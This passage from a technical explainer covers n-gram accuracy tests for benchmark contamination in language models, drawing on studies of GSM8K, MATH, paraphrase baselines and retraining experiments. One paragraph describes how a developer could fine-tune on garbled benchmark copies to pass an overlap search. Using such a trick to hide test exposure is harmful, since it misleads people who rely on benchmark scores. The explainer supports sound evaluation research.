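On 10,000 emails from its training data, the smaller Pythia 2.8B reproduced the 50-token target for 1.3% with greedy decoding, and for up to 9.04% with sampling and a very large number of attempts. Repeated attempts also give a model more chances to match the target by luck, but Hayes and colleagues found that it almost never reproduced 50 tokens of unseen emails, even after thousands of attempts. Lucky matches might be more common for a target of only five tokens of algebra.

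### Why matches come in clusters

The simple model has another fault, which is that it gives every token the same probability. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) criticises this assumption in a related calculation, the claim that a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It proposes two error rates, one for a few key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

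$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where k is the number of key tokens among the n. The formula is about correct answers, but it also suits the matching of published wording if the "key" tokens are those where the wording could differ. Suppose that an unseen text has a 50% chance of a match at each of these tokens and 98% at all others. A ten-token run with two such tokens matches 21% of the time. A ten-token run inside a formula may have none, and then it matches 82% of the time, exactly as often as the memorised text in the table. Extra length helps only if it adds places where the wording could have been different.

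There is good evidence that predictability is this uneven. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined mathematical reasoning by seven small models. Depending on the model, 64% to 78% of the tokens were top choices with a probability above 99%. But these tokens come from the models' own answers, and a published solution will contain more tokens that are hard to predict.

Easy tokens tend to come in runs, so long matches are more common than they would be if each token matched independently. On the MATH test split, Mistral-7B matches 32.08% of 5-grams. If every token had the same, independent chance of a match, that chance would be about 0.80, and the model would match 0.3208², or about 10%, of 10-grams. It actually matches 13.45%. Assuming the same starting points for both lengths, this means that when the first five tokens match, the next five also match 42% of the time, compared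 with the 32% expected under independence.

The difference looks small at ten tokens but grows with length. Suppose half of the text has a match rate of 0.87 per token and the other half 0.68. This mixture gives 32.2% at n = 5 and 13.5% at n = 10, almost exactly the measured scores. At n = 30 it predicts matches at about 0.8% of starting points, compared with about 0.1% for a single rate of 0.80. Many other mixtures would fit the two scores equally well, so 0.8% is not an estimate for Mistral-7B. But the likelihood ratio of 441 in the table assumes a single rate for all unseen text, so it could easily be several times too high.

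### The effect of length on real scores

The table gives the scores, in per cent, that Xu and colleagues measured on the MATH test split and on copies of it that ChatGPT had reworded. The last column is the ten-token score divided by the five-token score, which is how often a five-token match continues to ten.

| Model and text | 5-gram accuracy | 10-gram accuracy | Five-token matches that continue to ten |
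|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, original | 61.37 | 51.01 | 83 |
| Qwen-14B, paraphrased | 42.32 | 26.79 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 32.08 | 13.45 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B, paraphrased | 30.10 | 11.67 | 39 |

When n doubles, Qwen-14B's scores on the original and reworded texts both fall, but the gap between them widens from 19 to 24 percentage points. Matches on the original text usually continue, while those on the reworded text break off more often. We would expect this if the model has memorised much of the original. For Mistral-7B, the gap stays at about 2 points, and a match is about equally likely to continue on either text.

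The relative drop, the gap as a percentage of the original score, is less helpful here. It rises from 31% to 47% for Qwen-14B, but it also more than doubles for Mistral-7B, from 6% to 13%. A slight difference in predictability between the two texts is enough to cause that second rise. At n = 5, Mistral-7B scores 1.07 times as high on the original as on the paraphrase. Doubling the length should square that factor, to about 1.14, and the measured factor is 1.15. Relative drops are therefore comparable only at the same n, and a rise from 6% to 13% is not further evidence of memorisation.

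Qwen-14B also scores much higher than Mistral-7B on the paraphrases. It may be better at predicting mathematics, or it may have memorised formulas that survived the rewording. We therefore can't treat the whole difference between the two models' scores on the original text as evidence of memorisation.

These scores also give a rough likelihood ratio from real data. If we treat the original as seen text and the paraphrase as unseen, the ratio for Qwen-14B is 1.45 at n = 5 and 1.90 at n = 10. One match would then raise a 10% chance of memorisation to 14% or 17% respectively, much less than in the simple model. The true ratio for a memorised solution is probably higher, because the original score is an average over all problems, including any that the model has not memorised, and formulas left unchanged in the paraphrases may raise their score. Even so, a single match of five or ten tokens is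 weak evidence about any one problem.

Matching a whole benchmark item is stronger evidence of memorisation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts an item only if the model writes out the complete question and the reference answer, including any answer options, without having seen them in the prompt. The count ignores capitalisation and spacing but accepts no paraphrases. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test split, while three other recent base models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. To match a word problem, a model has to produce its names, objects and numbers as well as its wording. Skill gives the model no way to guess these details, and there are so many plausible alternatives that luck can't seriously explain a result like 80%.

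### What a long match can hide

As n grows, a match becomes more informative and a miss less informative. In the simple model, a memorised solution produces a miss 10% of the time at n = 5 and an unseen one 67% of the time, so a miss is about seven times as likely for an unseen solution. At n = 30, the rates are 45% and nearly 100%, so it is only about twice as likely. If 10% of solutions are memorised, a miss lowers the probability that a solution was memorised to 1.6% at n = 5, but only to 4.8% at n = 30.

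The Pythia example shows the problem in a real text. Of its 50 target tokens, only the 37th was not the model's first choice. If we move the starting point along those 50 tokens and always supply the original text before it, the results for different lengths are as follows:

| n | Possible runs within the 50 tokens | Runs that match | Share that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 41 | 89% |
| 10 | 41 | 31 | 76% |
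| 30 | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

One wrong token stops every run that contains it from matching, and longer runs are more likely to contain one. Wrong tokens affect more runs when they are spread out than when they are clustered. Suppose a developer trained a model on a lightly edited copy of a solution, in which every twentieth token differs from the benchmark, and the model predicts all the other tokens correctly. It would match 75% of 5-grams and 50% of 10-grams, but no runs of 20 tokens or more. A tester who used only n = 30 would find no sign of memorisation, even though the model predicts 95% of the solution's tokens correctly.

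This makes the zeros in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* hard to interpret. None of the four base models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, not even ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. The models may not have memorised these problems, but they would also score zero if they had memorised them and changed one word or LaTeX command in each. The zero on MATH-500 is therefore only weak evidence against memorisation, even though the high score on GSM8K is strong evidence for it.

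Long targets also leave fewer places to test. The invented solution about the roots of a quadratic has 37 tokens, so it contains 33 five-token runs but only 8 thirty-token runs, and those 8 overlap so much that they are almost the same test repeated.

In the simple model, five separate five-token matches are as strong evidence as one unbroken 25-token match, with a likelihood ratio of about 160 (1.225²⁵). A single wrong token spoils the 25-token match but at most one of the five shorter ones. In practice, the ratio for five matches will usually be below 160, because a solution full of routine algebra can be easy to predict at all five points.

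A tester who can see the model's rankings doesn't have to choose one n, because a single pass over the text gives the score for every n.

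## Can a model reproduce a solution it was never trained on?

A language model can reproduce parts of a solution it has never seen, sometimes long ones. A capable model can calculate or copy some mathematical text from the text before it. The training data may also contain a slightly different version of the solution. In either case, a tester would be wrong to conclude from a match that the model trained on the benchmark's own text.

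### Which parts of a solution are predictable?

A model needs little or no exposure to predict the following kinds of text:

- Numbers and expressions from the problem, which the prompt already contains.
- Forced algebra. After `$(x+3)^2=`, most solutions continue with `x^2+6x+9`, though a writer could put in an extra step such as `x^2+3x+3x+9`.
- LaTeX structure. An opening `\begin{align*}` needs an `\end{align*}`, and a `\frac` normally needs two pairs of braces.
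- Stock phrases, such as "the sum of the roots is".
- GSM8K's calculator annotations, which repeat the calculation just before them and are followed by a second copy of the result.

An annotation can fill a whole 10-gram. In the GSM8K item about Natalia's clips, the second line of the solution begins `Natalia sold 48+24 = <<48+24=72>>72 clips`. Suppose that the prompt ends just after `<<`, and that the tokenizer splits numbers into digits and treats `>>` as one token. The model can then get the next ten tokens as follows:

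| Next tokens | How the model can get them |
|---|---|
| `4` `8` `+` `2` `4` `=` | Copy the expression before the `<<` |
| `7` `2` | Add 48 and 24 |
| `>>` | Close the annotation, as in the first line |
| `7` | Start repeating the result, as in the first line |

A model that has never seen GSM8K could match all ten, because the prompt includes the first line of the solution, which shows how the notation works. The model needs to do only one addition, and the words after the result, "altogether in April and May", repeat the end of the question.

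The first `<<` in the solution is much harder to guess, but a model that produces it unprompted may have learned the notation from other items, including those in the training split. Xu and colleagues observed a related effect when they trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 benchmark items. The gap between its scores on original and reworded text also grew for 1,000 other items it had not seen. They point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model trained on both splits or only on the training split.

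### Deleting text and training again

The most direct way to check whether a model can complete unseen text is to delete it from the training data and train a new model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They first trained a model on all of the pages, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of each one. If greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly, they listed the 50-token sequence. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the list had 151,598 sequences.

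They then deleted the listed sequences, trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and gave it the same prompts. The mildest deletion removed only exact copies of the 50 tokens. Stricter versions removed every 50-token stretch of training text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with anything on the list. The results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model were:

| Deleted text | Share of training tokens deleted | Listed sequences the new model still completed |
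|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Shared run of 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Shared run of 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Shared run of 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

To find out why so many completions survived, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen sequences and found some for every one. One sequence came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which web pages quote with small differences in capitals and punctuation. Deleting only exact matches of one version leaves the other versions in the training data.

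The texts that the new model could still complete after the stricter deletions mostly followed a pattern. After the five-token version, it could continue a ten times table from "10 x 3 =". After the ten-token version, it could complete the contents list of a page titled "2005 AMC 10A Problems". MATH draws on contests like this one, but the model only had to count from one problem number to the next.

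One surviving completion, a puzzle about removing ten unit cubes from a 3 by 3 by 3 cube without changing the surface area, is closer to a benchmark item. The new model completed the puzzle's wording after the exact deletion, probably because other pages list it alongside different puzzles.

Liu and colleagues began with sequences that a model could already complete, which favours boilerplate and widely copied text, so the 40% is not a false alarm rate for benchmarks. The share would presumably be far lower for randomly chosen documents. They also found no case where the new model seemed to have composed the deleted text without near-copies or an obvious pattern to follow.

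Liu and colleagues had to delete nearly a third of the training data to remove all the shared five-token runs (last row of the table), compared with 1.6% for ten-token runs. Many five-token runs are common in English, so a five-token match in an n-gram accuracy test is weak evidence of which document the text came from.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact deletion with 1,000 sequences and a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. They report that the new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences, although their appendix gives the figure only as above 60%. Many of the texts their original model could complete were software licences and website boilerplate. These exist in numerous slightly different copies, which may be why their figure is higher.

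### Training on garbled copies

In the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make a model complete a text without ever showing it a long run from that text. They used passages of about 250 tokens that were almost certainly too recent for the models to have seen, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 2,000 garbled copies of each passage.

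How well the models reproduced the passage depended heavily on how the training copies were garbled. The models mostly failed when each copy contained only 25-token pieces of the passage surrounded by random tokens. They did much better when tokens were replaced throughout the passage, and even the smallest model could reproduce its target word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, since it changes the tokens but leaves the text readable. Larger models tended to do better.

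A dishonest developer could use this trick to train on a benchmark and still pass a search for n-gram overlap. But the developer would need the solutions to make garbled copies of them. If the model then scores high on n-gram accuracy, the test has correctly detected exposure that the search of the training data missed. Liu and colleagues failed to produce the same effect with natural training data.

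### What counts as having trained on a text?

These experiments make it harder to define what it means for a model to be trained on a text. Liu and colleagues use a common definition, under which a text is a member of a training set if it shares a run of n tokens with any text in the set. Changing one comma turns a member into a non-member if n is the length of the whole text, while a shared stock phrase can make a solution a member if n is 5. Liu and colleagues argue that no single n is satisfactory and, more fundamentally, that the definition ignores how developers process and construct the data.

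For a benchmark solution, training on it could mean any of these:

1. The developer included the benchmark file.
2. The data contained the same solution from another source, such as a forum.
3. The data contained a lightly edited version of the solution.
4. The data contained a similar problem with a similar solution.

If the text is not predictable, a long match is good evidence that at least one of these is true, but it can't easily show which. The fourth can apply to MATH even if a developer used only the training split, because of the near-duplicates that *Concise-9B* found between the splits.

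One reply is that near-copies still count as exposure. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) takes this view of memorisation, counting a sequence as memorised even if it has a semicolon where the training text has a comma. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, reproduces a draft of the deletion study with a similar concession, that completion is still strong evidence of membership even when the text does not meet the technical definition.

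If the question is whether a problem was new to the model, a near-copy of its solution in the training data counts as contamination, because changing a comma does not make the solution new. But an n-gram match alone does not show that the developer trained on the test file itself.

### Separating predictable text from memorised text

Other researchers have tried to build the distinction into the definition of memorisation. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. It could do this without having seen the whole sequence in training. They count a string as memorised only if training on it lets the model predict it better than it ever could by learning from everything else. Their score is

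$$\text{memorisation}(s)=\frac{\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}}{\ell_{\text{without}}}$$

where ℓ is the model's loss on the string s, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. ℓ_with is the loss when s is in the training data, and ℓ_without is the lowest loss the model reaches at any point when it trains on everything except s. If the two losses are 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.75. If ℓ_with is no lower than ℓ_without, the model has not memorised the string in this sense.

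Ghosh and colleagues list strings that simpler measures treat as memorised but that a model could predict from context, such as consecutive dates and numbered variable names. The list also includes a Bible passage and the checksum of a JavaScript file, a long string of effectively random characters. A model could not work out that checksum by reasoning, so it must have seen other copies. Being able to predict a text without training on one particular document is therefore a weaker condition than being able to predict it without ever having seen it, and a benchmark tester cares about the second.

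The score normally requires retraining the model without the string. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) avoid retraining by comparing two probabilities from the same model: P(s | p), the probability of the continuation s after its real prompt p, and P(s), its average probability after thousands of unrelated prompts from the training data. They count s as memorised only if both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p)/P(s) are high. A famous name may be likely after many prompts, which would make its ratio low.

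On the largest models Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an ordinary test would label as memorised failed this stricter one. The highest percentages were for four-token names. Around 40% failed even in a set of 50-token continuations that each occur only once, with their prompt, in the training data. These percentages depend on the cut-off for the ratio, which they set separately for each model using text they judged easy to predict.

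This method would avoid counting stock phrases in mathematics as memorised, but it would not do the same for calculations. The ten tokens from Natalia's solution are almost certain after their own prompt and almost impossible after an unrelated web page. The ratio of these probabilities is enormous, so the test would count the tokens as memorised even if the model had only added 48 and 24. A better check for calculations is to change the numbers throughout the prompt and the target. A model that calculates should do about as well on the changed version, while one that has memorised the solution may give the old result.

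### Do stronger models match more unseen text?

We would expect a model to be able to reproduce a solution it was never trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker can predict more of the paragraph from knowing the language, and so has to memorise less. Similarly, a model that is better at mathematics can predict more of a published solution without memorising it.

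Suppose calculation alone is enough to predict the target n-gram at 20% of starting points. A model that calculates correctly half the time matches at 10% of all starting points this way, and a model that makes no mistakes matches at 20%. The stronger model's n-gram accuracy is 10 percentage points higher, although neither model has seen the benchmark. This effect is limited because skill doesn't help a model predict arbitrary choices of wording.

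The evidence is indirect and mixed. Tiwari and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more sequences, but a smaller share of those sequences generally met their stricter definition. This suggests that predictable text makes up more of the matches as models grow. In the deletion experiment, however, the share of completions that survived did not rise with model size. After exact deletion, 48% survived for the smallest model and 40% to 41% for the three larger ones, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters.

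Both studies used general web text and models that are weak at mathematics by current standards. A direct test would compare models of different mathematical ability on solutions written after all of the models were trained. Without such a test, a tester should be cautious about treating a strong model's higher score as a sign of contamination.

### Reducing false alarms

A larger n reduces false alarms from calculations and stock phrases, but it helps less with near-copies. Liu and colleagues required a match of 25 tokens in their main experiment and report similar behaviour with 50.

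A tester could also leave out predictable positions, such as every GSM8K target that lies inside a calculator annotation. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly developed language model, applies a more general filter before it measures memorisation. It divides the number of different tokens in a passage by the total number and excludes passages with a low ratio. This removes tables and repeated text, but would probably miss short calculations. The ten tokens in the worked example include seven different ones, a ratio of 0.7.

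Such filters can also remove real cases of memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the memorisation in emails and conversations to duplicated and templated text. This text is easy to predict, but it also appears in training data often enough for models to memorise it. A filter can't distinguish between these two explanations for a match.

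Testing several unrelated models on the same benchmark also helps. On one test set in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, all four base models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items, including two models with almost no matches on other benchmarks. The paper does not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. Similar scores from different models suggest that something in the text itself causes the matches, though the scores could also be similar because all the developers trained on the same leaked copy.

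## What score would a model that never saw the benchmark get?

A model that never saw the benchmark would still predict some of its text correctly, and how much depends on both the benchmark and the model. Seven of the models that Xu and colleagues tested showed little sign of contamination: three from Meta's Llama series, two from Google's Gemma series, Mistral-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B. They correctly predicted 13% to 19% of 5-grams on the GSM8K test split and 24% to 34% on the MATH test split, so a score of 30% would be normal on MATH but suspicious on GSM8K.

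We can't predict a model's clean score from its skill at mathematics. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, report that Llama-3-8B answers 50.2% of GSM8K test questions correctly and Llama-2-7B only 14.1%. Yet Llama-3-8B matches slightly fewer 5-grams, 13.3% compared with 15.0%. A likely reason is that Llama 3 has a larger vocabulary, so five of its tokens cover more text. No single threshold works for all models, so a tester has to estimate a clean score for each one.

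### Rewording the benchmark

Xu and colleagues estimate this score by testing the same model on a reworded copy of the benchmark. They would have preferred text that the model had certainly never seen, such as new exam questions, but it is hard to find new questions of matching difficulty for every benchmark. Instead, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each problem and its solution three times, which gave three versions of each split. The prompt asked for new expressions and sentence structures, but the same content and a similar style. Each rewritten GSM8K solution had to end with the answer after `####`, and any diagram code in MATH had to stay unchanged.

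The average score on the three versions serves as the estimate of the clean score. Two formulas then compare it with the score on the original:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{paraphrased}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\times 100\%$$

$$\text{train-test gap}=\text{relative drop}_{\text{train}}-\text{relative drop}_{\text{test}}$$

M is the n-gram accuracy on the original text or the average over the paraphrases. For Alibaba's Qwen-7B on GSM8K at n = 5, the numbers in per cent are:

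| Split | Original | Three paraphrased versions | Average of the three | Difference | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 38.47 | 21.37, 21.85, 21.33 | 21.52 | 16.95 | 44.06 |
| Test | 22.30 | 20.15, 20.86, 20.20 | 20.40 | 1.90 | 8.52 |

The train-test gap is 44.06 − 8.52 = 35.54 percentage points. Qwen-7B is far more familiar with the original wording of the training split than of the test split, which suggests that Alibaba trained it on the training split or a close copy.

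The second subtraction is needed because rewording can lower a clean model's score too. If rewording affects both splits equally, subtracting one drop from the other removes the effect. Among the seven models above, the relative drop ranges from about −1% to 8% on GSM8K and from 5% to 10% on MATH, so Qwen-7B's drop of 8.52% on the GSM8K test split is barely unusual.

Using these seven models as a baseline is somewhat circular, since they count as clean partly because their drops are small. Two of them, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, may not be clean, since their accuracy was 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points lower, respectively, on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself.

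### How the paraphrases differ from unseen text

GPT-3.5 has its own writing style. The example in the MATH prompt changes "Substituting in" to "By inserting", and changes the opening of a problem from "If the system of equations" to "Examine if the pair of equations". The rewritten problem is less natural and slightly changes the task, because the solver now has to check whether a solution exists. Such text may be harder to continue even for a model that has never seen the original.

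For some models, the effect seems to go the other way. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 has a perplexity of 4.17 on the original solutions in the GSM8K training split and 3.76 on the paraphrases, so it predicts GPT-3.5's wording better than the original. This may be because Microsoft trained it largely on text written by another language model. Its relative drop on MATH is also unusually small, at 0.8% on the training split and 0.1% on the test split. Memorisation could therefore be harder to detect in a model trained on text in this style.

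The three paraphrased versions also differ from each other, although they came from the same prompt. On the MATH training split, all 31 models have their lowest 5-gram accuracy on the first version, and the paper does not explain why it is harder. Mistral-7B's relative drop would be 8.7% with the first version alone, but 4.3% with the second and 4.1% with the third. Averaging the three makes the result less dependent on any one version, though a fourth could still shift the average.

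More seriously, paraphrasing leaves much of the original intact. In one GSM8K problem, Hana sells 4/7 of her stamp collection for $28. The paraphrase rewords the sentences around the calculations but leaves `<<28/4=7>>7` and `<<7*7=49>>49` unchanged. A model that learned these calculations from the benchmark can reproduce them in the paraphrase too. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* uses a reworded GSM8K test set, with the same numbers, as a source of contamination.

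Exposure can therefore raise the score on the paraphrases as well as the originals. When Xu and colleagues deliberately trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K items, its 5-gram accuracy rose from 17.06% to 50.62% on those items and from 15.77% to 40.29% on paraphrases of them. After training, the paraphrased score was only 20% lower than the original score, in relative terms, whereas the model's score on the originals before training was 66% lower. Some of the improvement comes from learning GSM8K's general format, but the paraphrased score is clearly not what the model would have got without exposure.

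### Small scores make the relative drop unstable

The relative drop divides by the score on the original text, so a small change can have a large effect when that score is low. Ten-token scores on GSM8K are often low. The table shows two models with similar train-test gaps but very different scores (all in per cent, except the gap, which is in percentage points):

| Model | Training split, original | Training split, paraphrased | Test split, original | Test split, paraphrased | Train-test gap |
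|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 44.12 | 12.28 | 23.40 | 11.84 | 22.77 |
| Phi-2 | 8.61 | 6.77 | 6.97 | 6.92 | 20.65 |

Phi-2's gap comes entirely from differences of 1.84 points on the training split and 0.05 points on the test split. If its score on the original test split were one point higher, the gap would shrink from 20.65 to about 8. The same change would reduce Qwen-1.8B's gap only from 22.77 to about 21. A one-point change is plausible, since the standard error of Phi-2's test score is between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

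Xu and colleagues warn about this and mention Phi-2. The remedy is to report the difference in percentage points and both original scores next to every relative drop.

Anyone who reuses the ten-token results should recompute the relative drops, because the tables give them as fractions for Grok-1 and Llama-3-8B but as percentages for the other models. Llama-3-8B's ten-token scores on GSM8K and MATH are also almost identical, even for the individual paraphrased versions, so one row is probably a copying error.

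### The gap disappears when both splits leak

A train-test gap near zero means only that the model is about equally familiar with the two splits. It may have seen neither or both. Qwen-7B on MATH shows how misleading this can be. Its 5-gram results are below, next to those of Gemma-7B:

| Model and split | Original | Average of paraphrases | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, training | 58.09 | 38.97 | 32.91 |
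| Qwen-7B, test | 53.01 | 37.79 | 28.71 |
| Gemma-7B, training | 33.90 | 31.10 | 8.26 |
| Gemma-7B, test | 33.03 | 31.47 | 4.72 |

Qwen-7B and Gemma-7B have similar gaps, 4.20 and 3.54 points, but rewording lowers Qwen-7B's test score by 15.22 points and Gemma-7B's by only 1.56. The most natural explanation is that Qwen-7B trained on text from both splits.

A gap of this size can also arise by chance. Before Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K, they compared two samples of 1,000 items, one of which they were about to use for training. The gap between the samples was already 4.85 points.

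The train-test gap is therefore useful for detecting a model that trained on one split much more than the other, but it can't show that a model never saw the test split. The relative drop on the test split is more informative about that, though it has no second subtraction to remove the effect of GPT-3.5's style. A tester can compare the drop with several other models' drops on the same split, as in the table.

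### New problems as a baseline

New problems avoid one fault of paraphrases because they don't repeat the original calculations. *Skywork* (2023), a report on a bilingual language model, used an early version of this comparison to measure models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on GSM8K's training split, its test split and new problems that GPT-4 had written in the same style. A model that has seen none of them should have about the same loss on all three.

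*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) repeated the comparison. Llama-2-7B had a loss of 1.50 on the GSM8K training split and 1.49 on both the test split and the new problems. Qwen-7B had a loss of 0.78 on the training split, 1.33 on the test split and 1.20 on the new problems. This agrees with the n-gram result that Qwen-7B predicts the training split unusually well.

New problems are a fair baseline only if their text is as predictable as the benchmark's, and GPT-4's imitations may be easier to predict. Qwen-7B had a lower loss on them than on the human-written test problems, as did InternLM2-7B-Base (1.64 against 1.73). If the new problems are easier to predict to begin with, a small amount of test contamination could go unnoticed.

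Contest problems that appeared after a model's release are human-written, and the model can't have trained on them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used such problems in a related test. They gave models the first 60% or 80% of a problem's text and counted how often greedy decoding reproduced the rest exactly. The published solution played no part. AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench were both newer than the models. The results, in per cent, were:

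| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

A model that never saw the benchmark can still score above zero, even on this stricter test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems when shown 80% of the text, and Llama-3.1-8B completed three. AIME problems often end with a standard request, such as finding m + n for a fraction m/n in lowest terms, so the missing part can be easy to guess.

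The results also show why newer problems alone are not enough. Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of MATH-500 but only 5% of LiveMathBench. Either it has seen some of MATH-500, or the endings of those problems are easier to predict. If they are easier, subtracting the LiveMathBench score from the MATH-500 score would exaggerate memorisation. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case because they compare Llama with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores the same on LiveMathBench but 48 points higher on MATH-500. Differences in the text can't easily explain this gap, since both models were given the same problems.

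Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposes a general requirement for a reference set. If the model has seen neither set, a reader should be unable to tell better than by chance whether an item comes from the benchmark or the reference set. Sets divided by date often fail this requirement. On WikiMIA, which contains Wikipedia texts from before and after a cut-off date, a classifier using only surface features picked the right group about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On two parts of the Pile, the same kind of classifier could not distinguish training text from text that the Pile's creators had held back.

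A tester could also run this check on paraphrases. We expect a classifier to recognise GPT-3.5's style fairly easily, in which case the paraphrases would fail Braun's requirement. The train-test gap might still be fair if the paraphrases differ in style from the originals by the same amount in both splits.

GSM1k probably comes closest to a matched set of new problems. Zhang and colleagues had people write it without language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. The researchers then discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.

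The researchers also tested models that predate GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. This is a weak check because those models could solve hardly any of the problems. The largest GPT-2 model answered 0.9% of GSM8K correctly and 0.7% of GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues matched GSM1k to GSM8K to compare the share of correct answers on each. A comparison of n-gram accuracy would also need solutions with the same layout, calculator annotations and typical wording, and problems and solutions of similar length. Otherwise the starting points for the predicted n-grams would fall in different kinds of text. A new set also stops being a reliable baseline once it is public. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it.

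### Clean models as a baseline

Another option is to keep the benchmark text the same and compare the suspect model with a clean one. This removes any difference in wording, but now the models may differ in skill, training data and tokenizer. For Qwen-7B's 53.01% on the MATH test split, the choice of baseline makes a large difference:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Qwen-7B's excess, in percentage points |
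|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, same text | 25.33 | 27.68 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, same text | 34.07 | 18.94 |
| Qwen-7B, paraphrased text | 37.79 | 15.22 |

DeepSeekMath-7B is probably a better comparison than LLaMA-7B because its developers trained it for mathematics. The paraphrases give the smallest excess, perhaps because Qwen-7B also benefits from calculations that the rewording left unchanged. All three comparisons leave a large excess, but we can't tell from them exactly how much of the score comes from memorisation.

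DeepSeekMath-7B and LLaMA-7B appear clean, but stronger evidence requires a model whose training data is public or older than the benchmark. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* includes Pythia-12B partly because anyone can inspect its training corpus, the Pile. Xu, Liu and colleagues found no contaminated GSM8K questions in the Pile, though their search can miss reworded copies.

Pythia-12B is also a poor match for current models. It answers only 3.6% of GSM8K questions correctly, so a modern model could score higher on n-gram accuracy just because it can do the arithmetic.

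The fairest comparison would be with a model trained the same way as the suspect model, but without the benchmark. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* makes this comparison by training models of the same size on web text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. Even the model with no added copies may have seen a few of the problems, because some could already have been in the web text. Outsiders can't train a matching clean version of a commercial model.

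Benchmark makers could provide a fair baseline more easily by keeping a random part of every new benchmark out of the public release, as Braun recommends. The same people would have written both parts in the same format, so a clean model should get the same n-gram accuracy on each, apart from chance. If the makers of GSM8K had held back a random half of its 1,319 test problems, chance would not easily explain a difference of more than about 2 to 4 percentage points between the halves for a model with a clean score near 15%.

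## How well does the probe detect contamination when the truth is known?

Researchers have tested n-gram accuracy on items they knew were or were not in a model's training data, either by training a model on part of a benchmark or by finding problems in a public training corpus. It detected contamination well when a model had trained heavily on distinctive text. On mathematics problems that had appeared in ordinary pretraining data, it did about as well as guessing.

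### Training Mistral-7B on benchmark items

Xu and colleagues took two sets of 1,000 items from each benchmark. They trained Mistral-7B on one set (the seen items) and held back the other (the unseen items). The model went through the seen items 20 times for GSM8K and 8 times for MATH. In one version it learned to predict the full text of each item, and in the other only the solution. The 5-gram accuracies, in per cent, were:

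| Benchmark | Training | Seen items | Unseen items | Rise on seen | Rise on unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 17.06 | 16.62 | | |
| GSM8K | Full text | 50.62 | 43.52 | 33.56 | 26.90 |
| GSM8K | Solutions only | 48.22 | 42.08 | 31.16 | 25.46 |
| MATH | None | 33.24 | 31.64 | | |
| MATH | Full text | 51.28 | 35.66 | 18.04 | 4.02 |
| MATH | Solutions only | 49.04 | 34.02 | 15.80 | 2.38 |

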